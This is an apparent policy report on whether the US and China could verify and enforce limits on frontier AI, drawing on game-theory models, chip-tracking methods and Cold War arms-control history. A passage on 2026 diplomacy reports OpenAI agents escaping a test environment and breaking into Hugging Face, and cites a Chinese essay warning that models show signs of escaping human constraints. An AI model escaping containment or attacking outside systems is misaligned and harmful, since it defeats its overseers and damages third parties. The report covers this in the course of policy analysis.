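In the model, inspectors have to detect cheating quickly. With the main case's numbers, if a defector's chance of winning starts at 50 percent and rises four percentage points for each month the cheating goes unnoticed, inspectors have about six months to find it. If AI systems make research five times faster, inspectors have about five weeks.

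Each side must also believe that the other will keep the agreement. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if both cheat. When a lone defector would win 60 percent of the time, a side should keep the agreement if it is at least 42 percent confident that the other will. When a lone defector would win 70 percent of the time, the agreement still passes the test above, but each side needs to be 83 percent confident. Mediocre inspections could therefore leave an agreement stable in theory but very fragile in practice.

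Aarne and Petrie admit that the model treats losing to a rival as just as bad as extinction, which makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the dividing line in the main case would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

The same inequality can show whether a leader would sign. Aarne and Petrie think that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible numbers. With their main numbers it would not, since racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement 1. It would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions worth a further 0.08. The follower expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could easily make these concessions and still gain from the agreement. But it would have to make them early, because the leader has little reason to trust the follower to keep its promise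 once it has caught up.

### Finding the chips

To verify that a rival is keeping the plan, a state must know where the rival's chips are and what they are being used for. Finding the chips is easier, because frontier AI needs large buildings and a lot of electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that satellite images did not always match what the companies had announced. Satellites therefore provide a check that does not depend on the owner's honesty.

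But public information leaves a lot out. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American, although Epoch is adding more from other countries.

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in enormous data centres, and that customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers would help trace the rest. This does not conflict with Epoch's figure, because Epoch isn't trying to find every chip and has no power to demand sales records. But the 98.5 percent estimate depends on each government honestly disclosing its companies' records, or on the other side being able to tell when it hasn't.

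To verify new chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest posting staff from each bloc at the factory, sending chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and taking a few apart to check for alterations. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip when a batch contains 1,000 altered chips, and over 99 percent when it contains 5,000. Random checks are therefore good at catching anyone who tampers with enough chips to train a large model, but nearly useless against someone who needs only one altered chip to smuggle out a finished model.

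Governments would also keep spying. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for secret data centres and report what they find to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but create so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. The shift to human sources may help inspectors, because a secret AI project needs engineers and builders, any of whom could talk.

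### Finding out what the chips are doing

Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage doubts that outside observation alone will ever reveal whether a country is using its computing power for authorised purposes. A country may also control a data centre on another's territory.

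Brundage suggests that inspectors ask a site's operator to account for all the computing its chips could have done. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors can work out this maximum if they know how many chips the site has. If the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can explain only 95 percent of a month's capacity, the missing 5 percent is equivalent to 5,000 chips running in secret all month. Brundage calls this unexplained part "dark compute" and thinks inspectors could reduce it to an acceptable level.

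The operator also has to prove its account is true without giving away trade secrets. Proposals include security features inside the chips and monitoring devices that attach to them. But each side might suspect the other of building a hidden weakness into these features or devices. Many people already suspect that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each device two security processors, one from each bloc, and having the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc then has to trust the other's processor. Both blocs would still need to trust the casing, which might mean putting one bloc's casing inside the other's.

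| Question | Main evidence | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, company records | Usable now |
| Where do new chips go? | Sales licences, inspectors at factories | Export licences exist, but joint inspection does not |
| What are known chips doing? | Monitoring devices and activity logs | One to two years away, by Plan A's estimate |
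| Can chips refuse forbidden work? | Tamper-proof processors in each device | Still research |

The estimate of one to two years reported by Astral Codex Ten may be optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile government. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial security hardware would often not be good enough, because chip companies design it to resist weaker attackers and rush it to market. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's first set of monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

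Chips that block forbidden work could make cheating more rewarding than chips that only report it would. If both countries rely on reports and one breaks the rules, the other can start racing as soon as it finds out. If the chips enforce the rules and one country secretly disables the lock on its own chips, its rival's chips stay locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies on blocking might be less stable, because a successful defector would be more likely to win.

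### Why hidden chips might not be enough

Under Plan A, each side assumes that the other has hidden the missing 1.5 percent of its chips and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's team thinks such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A member of the team writes in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that the secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal. The team gives the project about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts by 2040 without anyone noticing.

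The estimate of a decade roughly follows from the team's rule that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. By that rule, if a leading lab could have completed one in a year, a secret project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 11 years. If the project hid three times as many chips, it would need about five years. If ten times as much compute only doubles the speed, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need less than three years.

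Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that anyone who finds these shorter times believable should be even more worried about the present, because if a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, the big labs could probably do it in a few months. That is a good argument for having some agreement, but a weaker argument that this agreement would work. While the big labs obeyed a limit on capability, a secret project would only need to pass that limit unnoticed, even if it were slower than the labs at full speed.

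Better algorithms are the greatest threat to the estimate. The draft treaty discussed earlier relies on research showing that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project with a thirtieth of the leading labs' compute could reach, in about three years, the abilities those labs had when the deal began. Plan A requires companies to publish their better algorithms, so the project would not have to discover them itself. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful rivals will work, because anyone could hide a few such machines.

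Plan A therefore tries to get most of its progress from additional chips instead of new algorithms. Forethought also suggests favouring algorithms that work only at a very large scale, which a small secret project could not use. But it points out that banning dangerous algorithms is also risky. Companies would publish their ideas and governments would forbid some of them, so a country that decided to cheat could use all the forbidden ideas at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately.

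*Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain, so a government should not take much reassurance from the 10 percent estimate. Still, hidden chips may not be the most likely way for the plan to fail, because the team estimates that the deal is about five times as likely to collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 as a secret project is to succeed.

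### Exposed secrets and disputed evidence

A country might refuse inspections even if it meant to obey every rule, because inspectors who looked closely enough to catch cheating would also learn its military and commercial secrets. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often work in exactly the same way, whereas nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses and distinctive facilities.

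Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with different hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The distinction could make some inspections less intrusive. But it would do little to prevent loss of control, because a civilian lab could build a dangerous superintelligence without breaking any rule about military systems.

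Plan A would end research secrecy by having companies publish live logs of what their research data centres were doing. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks this is better than monthly audits, because a lab could misbehave for weeks between visits and auditors might mistake a dangerous training run for harmless safety research. Rival companies would have the expertise to notice such a trick and a motive to expose it. But a government that worried about losing secrets to inspectors would probably worry even more about publishing them.

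The two sides must also agree on what the evidence means. Aarne and Petrie note that a country might refuse a particular inspection or study how to break the security devices without having built anything forbidden. It might also claim that chips hidden in a secret data centre were lost in transit. If the other side treats every such case as a violation, the deal will not last long, but if it ignores them, it will miss the start of a real attempt to cheat.

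Finding one secret data centre would also make people wonder how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the guilty country could rebuild trust by accepting stricter inspections for a time. That might work after a small violation, but after a large one the other side may think the guilty country is already so likely to win that waiting is too risky.

### Could each side hold the other's data centres hostage?

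Plan A's last protection against cheating is mutually assured compute destruction, which relies on the kill switches and exposed data centres described earlier. In Kokotajlo's account, each chip might need a regular code from the rival country and stop running if the code didn't arrive. If the rival's troops came to seize a data centre, the staff would probably destroy the chips to prevent their capture.

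This arrangement deals directly with the commitment problem, because a state can tolerate its rival growing stronger if it can take the new strength away later. But it can take away only the chips, and Forethought thinks even that might fail. Detecting a defection could take days, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then. A defector could also prepare by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism and flying in soldiers to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres.

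A third AI power would complicate things further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could destroy all of them by itself. The United States would have to rely on China to help stop a European project, and China and Europe might even cheat on the plan together.

Forethought worries most that a country would choose not to retaliate if its rival cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheating rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own.

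Suppose China's position is worth 100, and mutual destruction of data centres would reduce it to 60. If an American violation gives China a 30 percent chance of losing everything, China expects 70 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. If the chance is 50 percent, it expects only 50, so it should destroy the American data centres if that removes the danger. But suppose the Americans have already copied their best model to a safe place, and destroying the data centres only reduces the danger from 50 to 30 percent. China then expects 42 from destroying them and 50 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. China's threat to destroy the data centres is therefore most believable when a violation is obvious, very dangerous and still at an early stage.

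The threat of destruction also becomes less believable as the plan succeeds, because destruction would do more harm the more each economy depends on AI. If destruction would reduce China's position to 30 instead of 60, China would carry out the threat only if it saw a greater than 70 percent chance of losing everything otherwise.

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival might not dare to act. He imagines a new American president who favours AI and lets companies start an intelligence explosion because they seem to have found a safe method. Other countries have doubts but hesitate to wreck their economies over something that will probably be fine. He argues that these countries would at least have had several more years to study the danger, and that they would act if they were truly terrified. His argument is reasonable if they can judge the danger accurately, but he also says his greatest worry about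 Plan A is that regulators will approve something unsafe.

Kokotajlo wants destruction to be this painful so that nobody would use it over a tariff. But either side could still use the power for purposes unrelated to AI safety, and Kokotajlo himself mentions a war over Taiwan as one way the deal might break down. China might use it for economic advantage, but the United States would have more to gain in compute, because destruction would restore its ten-to-one lead. Beijing would have good reason to worry that an American president might consider that lead worth a deep recession.

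To make retaliation more certain, Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. A potential defector could then no longer hope that its rival would be too afraid to retaliate. But such a system might bomb data centres because of a false alarm, and both governments would have to trust the AI that made the decision, which is the same kind of trust that Consensus-1 requires in *AI 2027*.

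A milder threat might be more believable and less dangerous. Brundage recommends a range of penalties with clear triggers, from trade restrictions to switching off chips remotely, so that a country doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and wrecking its own economy. Withholding the codes for a day would be one of the milder penalties. But a penalty that does little harm to the country imposing it is also easier to use in a trade dispute.

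Aarne and Petrie describe a feature that could ease this problem. When a chip's permission expired, it would fall back on basic rules that still allowed most ordinary work but not AI research. If a rival refused to renew the permission, hospitals and factories could keep using their AI systems while AI research stopped. Each side could then respond to a suspected violation without ruining anyone, and would have less to fear if the other abused its power to refuse renewal. Aarne and Petrie expect the feature to be technically very difficult to build into the first generation of devices, so an agreement signed in the next few years would probably have to do without it.

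## How did the Soviet Union answer the American offer on atomic energy?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan that would also have kept the Soviet Union from building any. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. This is the closest historical parallel to a leader in AI offering its rival a shared plan.

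### What Washington offered

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, because they thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes.

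*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still build safer reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to fall back on.

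The American monopoly would end in stages. The United States would share theoretical knowledge early and hand over its bombs last, and the plan set no date for it to stop making more. The consultants expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years anyway. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants would still be in the United States, which would be in "a favorable position", but this gave the Soviet Union a reason to worry.

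President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it before he did. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto to protect itself. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and punishments were in effective operation, according to the text of the speech that Herbert Evatt, the Commission's Australian chairman, sent his government (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*).

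OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes enforcement as Baruch's only major change. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds that Baruch left most mining to private companies and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. Starting with the survey would have let the United States learn Soviet secrets and then back out having given up very little. But the consultants had also put control of raw materials first, so Baruch was not solely responsible for the order of steps that troubled Moscow.

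Some Americans saw the problem at the time. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Wallace and Acheson also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. By then, Baruch had stressed the importance of the veto issue to the American public so often that he had little room to compromise.

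### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with his own plan. According to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months of signing. Committees would work on policing and the exchange of scientific information. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

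Only the United States had any atomic weapons to destroy, so under the Soviet plan it would have lost its whole advantage in three months, perhaps before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets before the Americans disarmed. The Soviet plan reversed that order.

The Soviet Union made some concessions on inspection. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance. By October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, was warning that this position made the Soviet Union look opposed to any control. On 9 November Stalin personally approved a call for permanent international inspection, as the historian David Holloway shows from cables in Stalin's archive in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In February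 1947, the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show, Gromyko accepted that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority vote. He still insisted that the ban come first and that the veto apply to sanctions.

On 30 December 1946, the Commission had already voted on a report based on Baruch's proposals. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

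That surprised most American planners. Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He believed the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium, but he kept that effort secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

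### Why did Stalin refuse?

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Soviet Union opposed the plan because it limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in a Soviet disadvantage. The disadvantage was meant to be temporary, since eventually no country would own atomic weapons and the atomic plants would be spread evenly. But Stalin would have had to give up a bomb he was about three years from testing, in exchange for American disarmament at some unstated date. Even after disarming, the Americans would have kept the experience of building a bomb, so they would have started well ahead if the plan had then collapsed.

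Inspection was a separate obstacle. Foreign inspectors could weaken a closed dictatorship simply by travelling around in it, and they could also show an enemy where to drop its bombs. The fear of bombing was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they did not know where to look, and inspectors would have told them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's existence.

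It may also be that no terms would have worked, because Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, even though the war had ruined the country. One historian estimates that the programme cost more than the American one. Zaidi and Dafoe cite several historians of Soviet policy who find that Stalin was fully committed to the bomb and did not seem to fear either its effects or an arms race. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, argues that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and that a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so, which means his attention to the negotiations does not show that he wanted an agreement. If so, his approval of inspection in November 1946 is weak evidence that he would have let the inspectors in.

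Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up America's. Truman had indeed lost interest in the plan by the middle of 1946. Lilienthal's group had been sincere, but the people who took over from it were much less so. Baruch and his advisers thought they had offered as much as was safe, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. American generals also wanted the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion.

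Of these explanations, Stalin's prior decision has the best evidence, because the programme was expensive and started before the Americans made their offer. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed for several reasons at once, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They also warn that historians know far more about American thinking than Soviet thinking.

But the United States never offered to stop making bombs while the controls were being set up, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded to better terms. The episode shows that the side that is behind may refuse a plan that leaves its rival armed during a long transition, especially if it expects to catch up soon. That counts against the idea that the side that is behind will generally be keener on a deal. The episode does not show that it would refuse a plan like Plan A, which would let it catch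 up.

### What had changed by 1972?

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles to two sites in each country, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The other agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and is usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, though each country could replace some old launchers with new ones on submarines.

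Both agreements were much less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. Neither country had to give up nuclear weapons or admit inspectors. Each would use its own satellites and sensors to watch the other, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements still prepared the way for later treaties that cut arsenals.

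At least three things had changed since 1946. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up, satellites could photograph missile silos, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Two proposals made soon after the crisis help show which of these changes mattered. In 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many missiles at the time, and the Soviet Union turned the proposal down.

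| Proposal | Rough parity | Spy satellites | After the Cuban crisis | Soviet answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | No | Refused |
| Test ban, 1963 | No | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed |

Fear may well have produced the test ban, but the Soviet Union gave up little by signing it because it could keep improving its weapons through underground tests. Fear and satellites were not enough to make it accept a freeze while it was far behind. It accepted one eight years later, when it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States and the Americans had more warheads and bombers. So parity looks like the most important difference for agreements that limit the weapons themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly name parity as one of the few circumstances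 in which control might have succeeded in 1946, because equals can more easily find a bargain that treats both sides alike.

The comparison is imperfect because Johnson's freeze would have needed more checking than satellites could provide, and by 1972 the Soviet Union also had a hostile China on its border and wanted to trade with the West. Because satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside the missiles, the two sides limited launchers and left out warheads.

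For AI, this suggests that a trailing developer will accept a hotline or shared tests, but will resist a limit on capability until it has nearly caught up. The Cold War provides no evidence about a deal that closes the gap, such as Plan A, because the Soviet Union caught up by racing and agreed to limits afterwards.

The ABM Treaty is the more encouraging of the two agreements because it stopped both countries from building something neither yet had, a missile defence covering the whole country. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty worked by keeping each side vulnerable to the other's missiles, much as Plan A would keep each side's data centres vulnerable to attack. A national missile defence also needs huge radars that take years to build, so each side could expect plenty of warning of cheating, whereas a secret AI project might give much less.

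### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference between the atomic race and an AI race favours an agreement on AI. A stored atomic bomb did not threaten its owner, so Stalin could see American bombs as the only danger, and the obvious remedy was to build his own. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger in an AI race, and a trailing developer that believed in it would have a reason to stop that Stalin never had.

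But the follower has to believe in the danger first. By June 1946 everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the war had made governments unusually open to radical ideas. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory, and may not produce a comparable shock before governments have to act.

Private ownership and commercial use make an agreement on AI harder than one on atomic energy was in 1946. The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over. Today's governments would first have to bind the private companies that develop AI. In 1946 people hoped atomic energy would provide cheap electricity, but it had hardly any commercial uses, whereas companies and governments already depend on AI. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that disarmament suits nuclear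 weapons better than AI.

The consultants of 1946 hoped to separate dangerous uses of atomic energy from useful ones. They relied partly on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding a substance that would make it useless for bombs but still good for generating power. Within weeks, other scientists doubted that denaturing would work, and it did not. Separating dangerous uses from useful ones is even harder with AI, because the same model can serve both.

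Another problem, Rendall and colleagues observe, is that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of what a system can do are often badly wrong. An AI treaty modelled on SALT I might therefore limit chips, which inspectors can count, while algorithms kept improving, much as warheads multiplied after 1972.

Parity may also be less valuable in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can strike back after any attack. That helps to explain why the two superpowers could accept unequal numbers of launchers under SALT I in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in AI. If a small lead in AI can grow into a decisive one, two countries that are nearly level may have more reason to race than the superpowers did then.

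AI also differs from nuclear weapons in speed. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, and another 23 to reach an agreement limiting its missiles. Today's AI rivals are much closer than those of 1946, with an average gap of seven months. But the SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, about four times as long as that gap. If AI negotiations took as long, several generations of models would come out before they finished, and each one could change who was ahead and what the treaty needed to limit.

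## Where do Beijing, Washington and the AI companies stand?

Talks between the United States and China on AI have started slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue. Its most concrete part is a channel for the two governments to warn each other about accidents, and officials were still setting it up six months later, a delay almost as long as the average time gap between American and Chinese models.

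### What the two presidents have agreed

After Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't limited to systems that exceed human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese State Council still used "AI" in its announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

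The two governments agreed to no limits on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or how much each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

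An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows why the definition matters. AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to state regulators, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. A government can't warn its rival about something its own companies haven't noticed, so a useful channel would need rules that make companies report quickly to their governments.

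The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said in November. Whether it did depends on what counts as an exchange. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. Trump and Xi then met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had taken the November date to refer to this meeting. If that is right, the exchange happened on time, but the two leaders covered AI, trade, Iran and farm exports in an hour. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for experts.

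Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which he said once that the promise covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered only major operations. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

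| Meeting in 2026 | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| Washington, September | Dialogue established, incident channel promised |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in major military decisions |
| Miami, mid-December (G20 summit) | Still to come on 5 December |

The Shenzhen promise goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also easy to make, since neither side can check the other's command systems and most generals would want to keep the decision themselves anyway. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with competition. The Miami meeting may not add much on AI, because the two presidents still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January.

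### Why Washington sees no need for a deal

Trump's main objection to a shared plan is that the United States is winning. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said just after Xi's visit, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax. Two weeks earlier he had said "whoever wins AI wins," according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

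Being ahead does not by itself explain the refusal. In the usual example from Roussel and colleagues' model, with a gap of 0.2, a leader that loses nothing but the victory when it loses control (C = 0) expects a payoff of 0.75 from a mutual race and 0.88 from an enforced joint pause, because racing spoils 15 percent of its wins. So even a leader with little fear of losing control should prefer a pause that preserves its lead. Trump's position makes sense if he thinks racing is close to safe, or if he doubts that China would keep its word. His talk of hoaxes suggests that he sees little danger. In that case, better inspections would not change his mind, though a frightening accident might.

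Trump sounded a little more cautious in Shenzhen, where he told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also promised in that speech to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all.

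Meanwhile, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. As in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States used leverage that it could have traded for Chinese commitments, and there is no sign that it asked for any. That leverage may also be shrinking. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it wants to build its own. If so, Friedman's idea of relaxing export controls in return for inspections would require Washington to offer better chips than the H200.

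Congress may act before the president does. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, is working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary test new models before release, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI also reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Either bill would create part of the inspection system that an agreement with China would need, since Washington cannot offer foreign inspectors access to laboratories it cannot inspect itself.

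### What Beijing says

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly about international rules. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control at the White House in September. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen, where he urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety even as Trump was rejecting global rules.

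In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

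The essay matters because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause depends on how afraid the follower is. But it is hard to know how much weight to give the essay. A government that wanted good terms from its rival would normally hide its fear, while one that wanted its rival to slow down would have reason to make the danger sound as grave as possible. A single essay is consistent with either motive, and it does not commit the leadership to anything.

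Domestic law would be better evidence, because domestic rules constrain China whatever the Americans do. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reports that on 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A general AI law has been on and off the official agenda since 2023, so this is still only a plan. A capability limit would have to apply to training, and it is not yet clear whether the standards will cover training or only finished products.

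### Limits for everyone, or only for the leader?

An optimist can conclude from these statements that Beijing would accept limits if Washington offered them. China's leaders talk about human control at every summit, have entered the dialogue and plan to regulate Chinese companies. A sceptic can reply that the country behind always gains when the one ahead slows down, so Beijing gives up nothing by calling for restraint. In *AI 2027*, China offers a pause only once it is losing badly.

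One episode does not fit the sceptical view very well. In September 2026 the heads of the main American labs said they wanted to slow down. A government that cared only about restraining America should have welcomed this. Instead, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), which quotes Guo, adds that people in China saw the calls as an American attempt to stay ahead. The labs wanted Washington to coordinate the slowdown with Beijing, so China would have had to slow down as well.

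At C = 2, the follower in Roussel and colleagues' model also rejects a pause that would leave it behind and accepts one that lets it catch up. Xi's own proposals (open-source models, shared platforms, help for poorer countries) would all make it harder for one country to stay ahead. Beijing therefore seems willing to discuss rules that leave it room to catch up, but not a slowdown on American terms. That position is reasonable for a country that is behind, and compatible with sincere worry about losing control.

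No American government has tested Beijing's support for human control of AI. As with the Baruch Plan, historians may be left guessing how the other side would have responded to a better offer. Beijing hasn't said whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and until it does, its support for human control is compatible with keeping everything inside them secret.

### Could a Chinese lab decide for itself?

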